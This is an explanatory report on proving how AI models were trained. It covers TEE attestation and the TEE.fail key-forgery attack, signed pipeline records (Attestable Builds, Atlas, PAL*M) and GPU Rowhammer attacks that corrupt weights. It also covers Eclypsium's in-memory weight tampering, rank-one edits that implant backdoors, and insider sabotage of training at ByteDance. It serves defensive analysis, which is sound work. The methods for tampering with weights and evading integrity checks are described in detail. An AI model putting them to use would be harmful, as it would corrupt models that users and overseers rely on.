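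The review could not establish how CUDA protects the datasets, weights and GPU kernels it transfers, the most important question for training, because the code that protects them is closed. The researchers saw CUDA obtain the expected encryption keys but could only infer how it used them. They also could not establish which part of the GPU creates the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different parts. Their server did not support several confidential GPUs in one virtual machine, so the findings apply to a single H100 and not to Blackwell's encrypted links.

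### Physical attacks on the processor

The GPU's report is useful only if the virtual machine that controls the GPU is genuine, and the evidence for that comes from the CPU. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *TEE.fail*, an attack that lets someone forge this evidence on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to SecurityWeek, places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The memory is encrypted, but SC Media attributes the weakness to Intel and AMD chips' use of deterministic encryption, which means repeated data can produce recognisable patterns. The researchers recovered secret keys from these patterns, in some cases including those that sign attestation reports. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, whereas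 The Hacker News (2025) reports that this device cost less than $1,000.

Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, also used a device on the memory connection, but they targeted servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, which current servers use.

An operator with a stolen signing key could forge a report that an ordinary virtual machine is a confidential one. The customer's key service would accept the report and release the key to the dataset. The operator could then read the data or change the weights during training, while every signature remained valid. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, describes a forged Intel report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense. *TEE.fail* also describes running GPU jobs outside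 any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation, without having to break the GPU's own protection.

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. According to the forum post, Intel cannot fix the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal software, and AMD plans no firmware updates. Schambach and colleagues designed EnclaveX for an attacker who can physically probe memory, yet it relies on Intel TDX to keep that memory secret.

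The attack is much less useful to an intruder who works remotely, or to another customer on the same machine. These attackers would need a flaw in the TEE's software or hardware design, and Gu and colleagues list 12 recent studies that found security flaws in the Intel and AMD systems. Intel and AMD can fix many of these flaws with updates, and a verifier can reject a processor that lacks them. But an attestation report doesn't show who has access to the server room. A customer who distrusts the operator's staff would need some other assurance, such as keeping the servers in a building the customer controls.

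## Signed records of each pipeline step: attestable builds, Atlas and PAL*M

A confidential virtual machine's start-up report describes the machine before it runs a job. To show how a model was produced, the hardware also has to sign a record of which code ran, what it read and what it wrote. People can then check the job without repeating it, so it doesn't need to be deterministic.

### Attestable builds for ordinary software

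Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) designed a signed record for compiled programs in *Attestable Builds*. They assume the attacker may work for the build service or cloud provider, have physical access to the machines, or control the network. They trust the TEE hardware and the public log that holds the records.

A build runs whatever commands the project's files contain, so a malicious build script could attack the program that writes the record. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because it protects a virtual machine from the host and not from code inside the machine. The design therefore runs the build in a sandbox within the TEE. A small program called the Enclave Client stays outside the sandbox, where the build cannot alter it. One build goes like this:

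1. The host starts a new virtual machine from a public image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. The Enclave Client starts the sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash.
3. The Enclave Client stores the hash and refuses any later replacement. Only then does the sandbox run the project's own commands.
4. When the build ends, the sandbox reports the hash of the finished program.
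5. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign the image measurement, the source hash and the program hash together. The host publishes the signed record in an append-only log and destroys the virtual machine.

Malicious code may control the sandbox by the time the sandbox reports the program's hash, but a false hash gains the attacker little because users compare it with the hash of the file they receive.

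Starting the virtual machine takes about 42 seconds. With an ordinary container as the sandbox, a set of 11 projects then took 94 minutes to build instead of 82, or 14 per cent longer. With gVisor, they took 134 minutes, 62 per cent longer than the 82-minute baseline. None of the projects needed changes to its source code, and five were packages that Debian Linux still cannot build reproducibly.

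Hugenroth and colleagues argue that their system would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a modified build machine would have produced the wrong measurement. Their other example is XZ Utils, a compression tool. An attacker backdoored it in 2024 by adding a file to the release package but not to the public repository. An attestable build would have forced the attacker to put the file in the repository, where others could read it, but someone would still have had to notice that it was malicious.

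The prototype uses Nitro, Amazon's TEE, so users have to trust Amazon even though the design treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker. Nitro enclaves also have no direct access to other hardware, so a training job on a GPU would need a different TEE, such as Intel's TDX.

### Atlas: linking the records of a pipeline

A build usually happens in one place, but a model passes through several systems. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a framework from Intel Labs that links the records of data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It has three parts:

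- An attestation client runs beside each step. It hashes everything the step reads and writes, collects the TEE's measurements and signs the result.
- A public log stores these records and the expected hashes of data, models and software. It extends the log used by Sigstore.
- A verification service checks each input before a step uses it. It checks the signatures and hashes, then the TEE evidence, and finally the input's history.

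Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. A user can follow these hashes from a deployed model back to the original dataset, much as an auditor follows the checkpoints of OPEN-1B.

Atlas is meant to catch a dishonest company that rents out training services, a website that distributes altered models, or a developer that lies about its data. Its security depends on trusting the log's operators and the people who check the records. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

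The prototype works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, a small language model from 2018. The prototype added less than 8 per cent to training time, but they call these tests preliminary and give no detailed timings. It runs the verification service in the same container as the attestation client, so a company running the pipeline would partly be checking itself.

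For large models, the main limitation is the GPU. Atlas protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but does not yet attest the GPU itself or cover training across several machines. An altered GPU could therefore return false results to an unmodified program, and the record would still look correct.

### PAL\*M: covering the GPU and large datasets

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) includes the GPU. It runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It can sign records of dataset preparation and statistics, training, fine-tuning, quantization (storing weights at lower precision), evaluation, single answers and whole chat sessions.

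Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the host, its disk and the network. They trust the Intel and NVIDIA hardware and exclude physical attacks, including those that attach a device to the memory bus, as in *TEE.fail*.

Large datasets don't fit in the protected memory, so the training program reads examples from an untrusted disk as it needs them. If the system hashed the whole file first, an attacker could replace some examples before the program read them, and the record would be wrong. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas has this weakness. PAL\*M instead hashes each example when the program reads it.

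Like Gan and Ghodsi's lattice hash, the combined hash doesn't depend on the order in which the program reads the examples. PAL\*M multiplies the individual hashes instead of adding them, and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. With hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and a prime of 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. If an attacker changes an example and its hash goes from 5 to 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime. It also hashes each example together with its position in the dataset, which reveals when a disk returns the wrong example.

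This adds about 2.4 milliseconds per example, which matters most when the program does little else with the example. These timings compare PAL\*M with the same confidential virtual machine without it:

| Operation | Without records | With records | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics for a dataset of books | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Preparing one-hundredth of that dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
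| Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Single answers from Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages, such as 42.5% for the dataset statistics, because they divide the extra time by the new total time instead of the original time. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the system can hash it once, and the extra time for training falls to a few seconds.

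The overhead should stay manageable for larger models, which spend longer on each example. Hashing the roughly 98 million passages used to train OPEN-1B, at 2.4 milliseconds each, would take one processor core less than three days, compared with 28 days of training. The bigger obstacle is that PAL\*M covers only one machine. The PAL\*M paper suggests that each machine could sign a record for its share of the data, but leaves open how to check the whole job if one machine is corrupt.

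### One fine-tuning job in the log

Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on 52,000 private question-and-answer pairs, using a rented server. It runs PAL\*M and publishes the records in a log like the one in Atlas. The record would contain the following:

| Entry | Where it comes from | What it lets a customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Code measurement | The processor hashes the virtual machine's image before starting it | The job used the reviewed operating system and training software |
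| GPU report | The GPU signs its firmware and configuration | The job used a genuine H100 in confidential mode |
| Base model, tokenizer and settings | PAL\*M hashes each file | The job started from the published Llama weights |
| Dataset hash | PAL\*M combines the hashes of the examples it read | The job used the dataset that an auditor examined |
| Output hash | PAL\*M hashes the fine-tuned weights | The customer has downloaded the same weights |

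The processor binds these hashes to the code measurement, and Intel's software on the server signs the result. The company then adds this signed record to the log, so the company cannot later withdraw it or show different versions to different customers.

The customer never sees the training examples, but the dataset hash is still useful if an auditor has read them privately and published the same hash. Without an auditor, the hash shows only that the company used some fixed set of data.

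Somebody also has to work out the correct code measurement by building the virtual machine's image from source code that others have reviewed. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for the first image. Attestation therefore still requires reproducible builds, but only for a fixed set of software and not for the training run.

### Where an unrecorded change can enter

Now suppose the company cleaned its data on another attested machine and saved the result to shared storage. An insider adds 50 poisoned examples before the fine-tuning job reads the file. The cleaning record contains the hash of the clean dataset, and the fine-tuning record contains the hash of the poisoned one. Both records are accurate and have valid signatures, so the change can be detected only by comparing the two hashes.

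Atlas makes that comparison automatically if both systems use it. If they don't, the hashes may differ even when nobody has tampered with the data. For example, an ordinary file hash of a dataset never equals PAL\*M's combined hash of the same examples. PAL\*M can sign a separate record stating that both hashes came from the same data. Producing this record took 5.6 minutes for one-hundredth of the book dataset. If the company also converts the file to another format on an ordinary machine, no signed record connects the two versions, and an outsider cannot tell the conversion from tampering.

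An attacker can also tamper with a step while it runs. Schambach and colleagues identified a gap that lets a Kubernetes administrator log in to the confidential virtual machine, where the administrator might alter the weights in memory just before the recording program hashes them. Similarly, the Enclave Client protects the source hash from the build but cannot detect whether malicious code in the sandbox changed the output. The measured image therefore has to block remote logins and any other way of adding code to a running job, including the sideloading that many training libraries allow.

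A complete chain still doesn't show how many other chains exist. A developer could run an evaluation 20 times with different random seeds and publish only the best score. To limit this for single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the customer issue an expiring random number, which the developer must include in the record.

### Attestation or replay

| | Attestation | Replay |
|---|---|---|
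| Results that vary between runs | No problem | The auditor cannot tell variation from tampering |
| Private data | Outsiders see only hashes | The auditor needs the data |
| Slowdown for the trainer | 11 to 24% for confidential mode in tests on one server, plus up to 6% for hashing in PAL\*M's training and fine-tuning tests | From 12% with CertiSum to nearly seven times as long with OPEN-1B, if other chips must get the same bits |
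| Work for the checker | Checking signatures and hashes | Repeating all or part of the run |
| Whom the checker must trust | The chip makers, and whoever can physically reach the machines | At least one honest auditor, and any software the auditors share |
| Largest training test | One server | 48 GPUs |

Being able to use private data is a major advantage for commercial developers. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Google already uses a related method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to find new words that people type. The phones encrypt their data so that only approved programs in a TEE can read it. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google publicly logs the software and cryptographic proofs and plans to extend the method to model training.

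The main weakness of attestation is that it depends on the chip makers' keys. Someone with physical access who extracted a signing key, as in *TEE.fail*, could forge the record of a whole training run. This is a particular problem when a developer trains on its own cluster and wants to convince outsiders, because the party being checked also has physical access to the machines. Attestation is more convincing when an independent company holds them.

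Hugenroth and colleagues argue that integrity attacks are harder than theft because the attacker has to act while the build is running. A training run that lasts weeks gives the attacker much more time than an hour-long build. Hugenroth and colleagues propose revoking the affected records and rebuilding on repaired machines if a flaw is found later. This is easy for a compiler, but for a large model it could mean months of retraining. They also propose running a build on chips from several manufacturers, so that users need to trust only one of them. For training, this would multiply the cost and require all the chips to produce the same bits.

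Attestation also shows only that the measured code ran. It can't reveal faults in the code or data, and neither can replay. If OPEN-1B's developers had attested their earlier run, which used faulty attention code, the hardware would have signed a correct record of a faulty computation. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) is inconsistent about this limit. It describes AICert, an early tool that uses a security chip found in most servers to sign records of fine-tuning, and says that a verifier can confirm that the job "did not introduce any backdoors". Later it acknowledges that AICert does not detect poisoned data or models.

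Some newer designs combine the two methods. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model's state in a TEE on the CPU and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The TEE then repeats a random sample of these calculations, so older GPUs without a confidential mode can be used.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a short fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replay randomly chosen steps during the run. The fingerprint is designed so that an attacker can keep it unchanged only by altering many weights at once, which a replay is more likely to catch. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory. But the trainer's own machine makes the record, and in the practical version the signing program is protected only by making its code hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the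 trainer cannot copy or change the program, which is a weaker basis for trust than a key inside a chip.

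## Changing model weights in memory: GPUHammer, GPUBreach and the Eclypsium demonstration

Most of the checks described so far examine a file. A server verifies a model's signature or hash, then loads the weights into GPU memory and works from that copy. If somebody changes a number in the copy, the file on disk still passes the check. A training run keeps its weights in memory for weeks, while a compiler may keep its output there for only a few seconds.

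An attacker can change a model's weights in memory by physically disturbing the memory chips or by taking over software that has permission to write to them. Researchers have demonstrated both, but only on models that had finished training.

### How Rowhammer works

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes each row every few tens of milliseconds.

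Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows near it. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a nearby cell can lose or gain enough charge to change its bit, an effect called Rowhammer. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the row it damages, so ordinary access controls don't prevent it.

Researchers described Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory in 2014. Manufacturers responded by adding trackers that detect heavily used rows and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but later attacks bypassed them.

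### GPUHammer: one bit in one weight

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. This workstation card, which some cloud companies also rent out, has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. The attack could flip eight bits across the four memory banks tested.

The researchers then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, as some cloud schedulers allow. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and the accuracy of the other four fell about as low.

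The damage depends on which bit flips. The 16-bit format used here has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips the researchers tried hit this bit. The other two hit the fraction, where they could change a weight by at most about 6 per cent, and they barely affected accuracy.

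The researchers could not choose which weight to hit, so they tried up to 50 positions per model, which took about half an hour. One of the flips destroyed nearly all of a model's accuracy after eight attempts on average. An owner would soon notice such a failure, but bit flips can also do less obvious damage. Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks on ordinary computer memory that used bit flips to give a model a backdoor.

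Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stopped the attack. It stores extra bits with each small group of data so that the memory controller can correct one flipped bit or detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning tests by 3 to 10 per cent, so many systems with these cards leave it off.

### From one bit to the whole machine

A flipped bit in a model weight harms only the program that uses that weight. Page tables are a more valuable target because they record which parts of physical memory each program may use. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as program data. If an attacker corrupts an entry so that it points to another page table, the attacker's program can rewrite its own permissions and reach all of the GPU's memory.

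Three teams presented attacks of this kind at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The GDDRHammer team tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and produced on average about 64 times as many bit flips as earlier work, according to the researchers' website, *GPU Memory Exploits*. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and the A6000. They produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams also took over the host computer.

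The third attack came from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used control of an A6000's memory to steal cryptographic keys and copy a language model's weights. Changing a single instruction in the GPU's copy of the cuBLAS library also cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, while their running time changed by less than 7 per cent. The classifiers' weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

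GPUBreach also took over the host with the IOMMU switched on, whereas GDDRHammer and GeForge took over hosts on which it was off. The IOMMU is supposed to contain a compromised GPU by limiting it to the areas of host memory that the driver has set aside for it. GPUBreach worked within those areas, where the GPU normally writes messages for the privileged driver. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. False values made the driver overwrite other parts of the host's memory, and the attacker gained root.

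A system that relies on the IOMMU therefore also relies on the driver to treat the GPU as untrusted. The researchers recommend that the driver copy and check everything the GPU sends before using it. GPU passthrough should limit the damage to one virtual machine, but the researchers tested only a GPU connected directly to its host.

### Error correction and data-centre memory

In 2025 NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, but the Toronto group defeated it the following year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same small group of data. ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and it may "correct" three to a wrong value without reporting an error.

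On an A6000 with ECC enabled, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also gained root on the host. After about four days of searching for suitable bits, they found one three-bit error that let them do this even with the IOMMU enabled.

| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | What the attacker reached | Worked with ECC on? | Worked with the IOMMU on? |
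|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Another user's weights | No | The attack did not target the host |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000, among 25 GDDR6 cards tested | All GPU memory and the host | No | Not shown |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | All GPU memory and the host | No | Not shown |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | All GPU memory and the host | No | Yes |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | All GPU memory and the host, shown on the A6000 | Yes | Yes, with one three-bit error |

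The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. This advice is reasonable against most of these attacks, but GPUBreach reached the host with the IOMMU enabled.

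All the successful attacks in the table were on cards with GDDR6. Large training runs mostly use data-centre chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nobody has shown a comparable attack on those. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30, the HBM card its developers tested. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards without HBM.

HBM may still be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests of HBM2 chips outside a GPU in which bits flipped after a row was opened about 20,000 times, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. NVIDIA's 2025 notice listed Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer might affect. Newer HBM also has error correction built into the chip, which can repair single bit flips and hide them from researchers.

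In a large training run, the developer normally has each GPU to itself. This is the more immediate protection, because an attacker must run a program on a GPU to hammer its memory. Smaller experiments on shared GPUs are more exposed. According to *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA's MIG partitions keep different customers' data in separate memory channels, which blocks the paper's attack on another customer's weights. The GPUBreach researchers list the effect of their attack under MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

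### Eclypsium's demonstration

An attacker who already controls privileged software can write to memory directly. The security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this in October 2026. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. It used a model that was answering questions, and Eclypsium assumed that the attacker controlled a "sufficiently privileged component". Eclypsium's report describes "an integrity gap" between the verified file and the live copy, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

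*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two tests. In one, the researchers remotely altered the model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. These changes are more worrying than GPUHammer's because the owner of a model that still answers most questions sensibly has little reason to investigate.

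Eclypsium demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA's platform but says the same problem affects other hardware. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Both can be right, because the protections depend on how the server is configured. In confidential mode, for example, the GPU's firewall should stop the host from writing to protected GPU memory, but an ordinary server doesn't have this barrier against an administrator or intruder with root.

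Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium also lists firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. A management processor is a small separate computer on the server's main board that lets administrators restart or update the server remotely, even when the operating system isn't running. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes flaws that could let an attacker put a lasting backdoor in the management processor's firmware on NVIDIA's DGX servers. The backdoor could then control all the software on the server, as well as training data and models. Reinstalling the operating system would not normally remove it.

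Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, so it benefits if customers worry about these attacks. Two outside hardware-security experts endorsed its findings, according to 何. The basic claim is also hard to dispute, since software that can write to a model's memory can change the model. Getting that access is harder, and the demonstration starts after the attacker already has it.

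Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need control of the host. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, ran a test in which a malicious Python module changed a model's weights in GPU memory. Their company, Stealthium, sells a detector for such changes. The module used rank-one model editing, a known method for changing what a model states about a particular subject. In general terms, the method adds

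W′ = W + uvᵀ,

where W is one layer's table of weights and u and v are two lists of numbers. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, 8,192 numbers determine a change to about 16.8 million weights. A program inside the job already has permission to write to the weights, so neither ECC nor the IOMMU would stop it.

### The same access during training

A model's weights should stay the same once training is finished, but during training they change at every step. What happens to an attacker's change therefore depends on its size, location and timing.

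Engineers would probably notice a very large error. Many training runs use BF16, which has eight exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits. The loss would jump or the calculation would overflow, and engineers would return to an earlier checkpoint, losing mainly some computing time.

Training may correct a smaller change, but only if the change makes the model worse on the training data. Suppose the loss near a weight's best value is shaped like a bowl with curvature a, and the training program uses a step size of η. In this simple model, each step multiplies the remaining error by

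1 − ηa.

If ηa is 0.001, 37 per cent of the change remains after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. If the loss hardly depends on that weight and ηa is one-millionth, 99 per cent remains after 10,000 steps. Real training is more complicated because weights affect one another and many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step.

A backdoor that responds to a rare phrase is more like the second case. If the phrase never appears in the training data, the loss does not directly penalize the backdoor, although other updates may gradually weaken it. An attacker could avoid that risk by waiting until the last few training steps to insert it.

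The program may also keep several copies of the weights. Commonly, the GPUs calculate with 16-bit weights and store more precise 32-bit versions, from which they make new 16-bit copies after each step. A change to a 16-bit copy lasts for one step, but it distorts that step's gradients and, through them, the 32-bit weights. A change to the 32-bit weights carries over into all later copies. If the GPUs divide the 32-bit weights among themselves, a change on one GPU spreads to the others when they next share the weights.

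The next checkpoint then makes the change permanent, because the program hashes and signs the altered weights. As with OPEN-1B, only replaying the interval in which the change happened would reveal it.

An attacker could also alter the training code instead of the weights, as GPUBreach did with cuBLAS. The GPU would then compute wrong results at every step, and an engineer could notice only by repeating a step with a fresh copy of the code.

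### Which defences would help

Firmware verification addresses the deepest of Eclypsium's routes. The checker hashes the firmware on each component and compares the result with a known good version. According to Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company's database contains 15 million such versions, and its checks don't use GPU time or interrupt long training runs. Verification could reveal a backdoor in a management processor. However, it does not check the weights, and it would not reveal an attacker who has root and uses the genuine driver, or one who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware.

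ECC is worth its modest overhead on GDDR6 cards because it stops the weaker attacks and repairs many accidental errors. But it protects only against physical disturbance. If a privileged program writes a false weight, the memory controller calculates a valid error-correcting code for it, so ECC does not detect the change. Administrators can also use ECC error reports to spot a Rowhammer attack, which usually causes many errors before it succeeds. Lin and colleagues caution that three-bit errors may not be logged and that the counter of repaired errors largely stops after a few thousand. They think memory chips need stronger protections, such as counting how often each row is opened.

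Repeated integrity checks are the most direct way to detect changes to the weights in memory, which a check of the stored file would miss. A server that only runs a finished model can hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals, as Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing would allow, and raise an alarm if the hash changes. An attacker could still change the weights briefly and restore them before the next check. If the server checks every ten minutes and the change lasts one minute at a random time, the chance of catching it is 10 per cent. The check should also cover the GPU's program code, or it would miss an attack like GPUBreach.

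Training changes the weights, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with, but they stay the same for most of each step. The program reads them while it calculates the gradients and changes them only at the end. It could hash the weights and the optimiser's saved state just after one update, then check them just before the next. This would require two hashes per step and would catch a bit that flipped between them, but not one that flipped during the short update.

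When several GPUs hold full copies of the same weights, comparing the copies takes less computation. In a deterministic run, they should match after every update, so the comparison would reveal a change to just one of them. This doesn't work for weights that only one GPU stores.

All these checks fail if the attacker controls the program that performs them. Someone with root on an ordinary server could alter the checker, replace the expected hash or suppress the alarm. A trusted execution environment would protect the checker from the host, but an employee with permission to change the training code could still turn the check off.

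## Insiders and stolen access: ByteDance and other incidents

Sandboxes and confidential computing are designed to keep unauthorized people from accessing a training job. Many people at an AI company are authorized, and an outsider who steals their credentials gets the same access.

### The ByteDance case

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu. The case became public that October through posts on Chinese social media. Fortune (2024) reported the rumours, which included code planted in a GPU cluster and damage of up to $10 million. Some posts said the intern had attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing.

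ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project in its commercial technology team. It said claims that the incident affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of more than ten million dollars were seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). TechNode (2024) reported that the company also said its official projects and other business were unaffected.

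凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes an internal notice of 5 November 2024 that dated the attacks to June and July and gave the motive as unhappiness with how the team shared out resources. The notice said that Tian wrote and altered code to attack the project's training jobs, but it did not explain how the code worked.

Later that month, a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A ByteDance insider told 凤凰网科技 that the company sued partly because Tian kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern. Tian now says he never denied what he did.

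The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling. Tian says the court rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the request for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

### Three accounts of the sabotage

Tian gave his own version on a podcast on 12 October 2026. Less than 13 hours later, a long statement appeared online with the names of former colleagues who vouched for it (five, according to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026)).

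| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | A research project's training jobs | One other intern's jobs | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A script, used about five times, that stalled or stopped jobs | Changes to model weights and shared training software that looked like random faults |
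| Motive | Unhappiness over resources | The other intern was stopping colleagues' programs | Not settled, but the attacks moved to the project that was gaining GPUs |
| Damage | Wasted resources | Disruption to that intern's experiments | Months of failed runs and debugging |

In all three accounts, Tian deliberately disrupted training. The methods in the last column are still allegations, and a ruling on breach of contract doesn't show which account is correct. Some early reports overstated the target. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) refers to infrastructure for large language models, but the two projects in the colleagues' statement generated images and video.

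According to the colleagues, LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs and depended on another model to turn text into numbers. They say Tian added noise to that model's weights. LlamaGen trained badly until one of its developers downloaded a fresh copy of the weights. Nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

They say he then altered the copy of PyTorch on the cluster where Goku trained. The changes affected the order of the data, the gradients and the communication between GPUs, but the logs still looked normal. At first Goku's training failed every day or two, and later it could not run for even three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took shifts around the clock. The colleagues also repeat the rumour about the meetings, and allege that Tian used what he heard there to adjust his code.

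On 30 July, a team member looking into another failure happened to notice strange changes to PyTorch's data-loading code on one machine. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, the team found what looked like sabotage scripts in Tian's personal folder.

### Which build control would have stopped it?

If Tian only stopped another intern's jobs, the weakness was in the control plane. A hermetic job is as easy to stop as any other. The scheduler should have let only a job's owner or an administrator stop it, and recorded who did. That rule might not have settled the original quarrel, because Tian says the other intern had administrator rights.

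If the colleagues are right, a hermetic build would have helped much more. Each job would have started from a read-only container image containing a reviewed copy of PyTorch, and the platform would have checked the image's hash at every start. Changes to the copy on the host would have had no effect. But this protection would have failed if Tian could change the approved image or get administrator rights on the hosts, and the colleagues say he used such rights to replace files.

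A much simpler check might have exposed the noise in the weights. The original file was public, so comparing hashes would have shown that the team's copy was different. The colleagues also say that the code for adding the noise was in the company's internal repository, in a change Tian had submitted. If changes had needed a second reviewer, that person could at least have asked what the code was for.

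Repeating a step on a clean machine could have distinguished sabotage from a hardware fault, as ByteDance's later OpGuard tool does for ordinary bugs. But the clean machine would have needed its own copy of PyTorch, because the test could have misled the team if both machines had loaded the same altered copy.

Tian was also in charge of a separate image model, trained on more than a thousand GPUs. He put up what he said was this model for colleagues to try, but they also allege that it was PixArt, an open model anyone can download. The engineer who installed it received a packaged program whose contents he could not read. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its report. If the company had required a signed record linking each installed model to its training run, a substitute would have had no valid record.

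### An old login that still worked

A second case in Beijing shows the damage an employee can do with access that the company forgot to remove. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer, surnamed Wang, whose department had moved to a new cluster. The company told staff they no longer had permission to use the old cluster, and all of them acknowledged the message, but Wang's old account still worked.

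On 3 September 2024 he logged in and couldn't find his own department's folder. He then started a command to delete everything in another department's folder and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operations staff traced it to his computer. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including the department's models for generating 3D objects and their training data.

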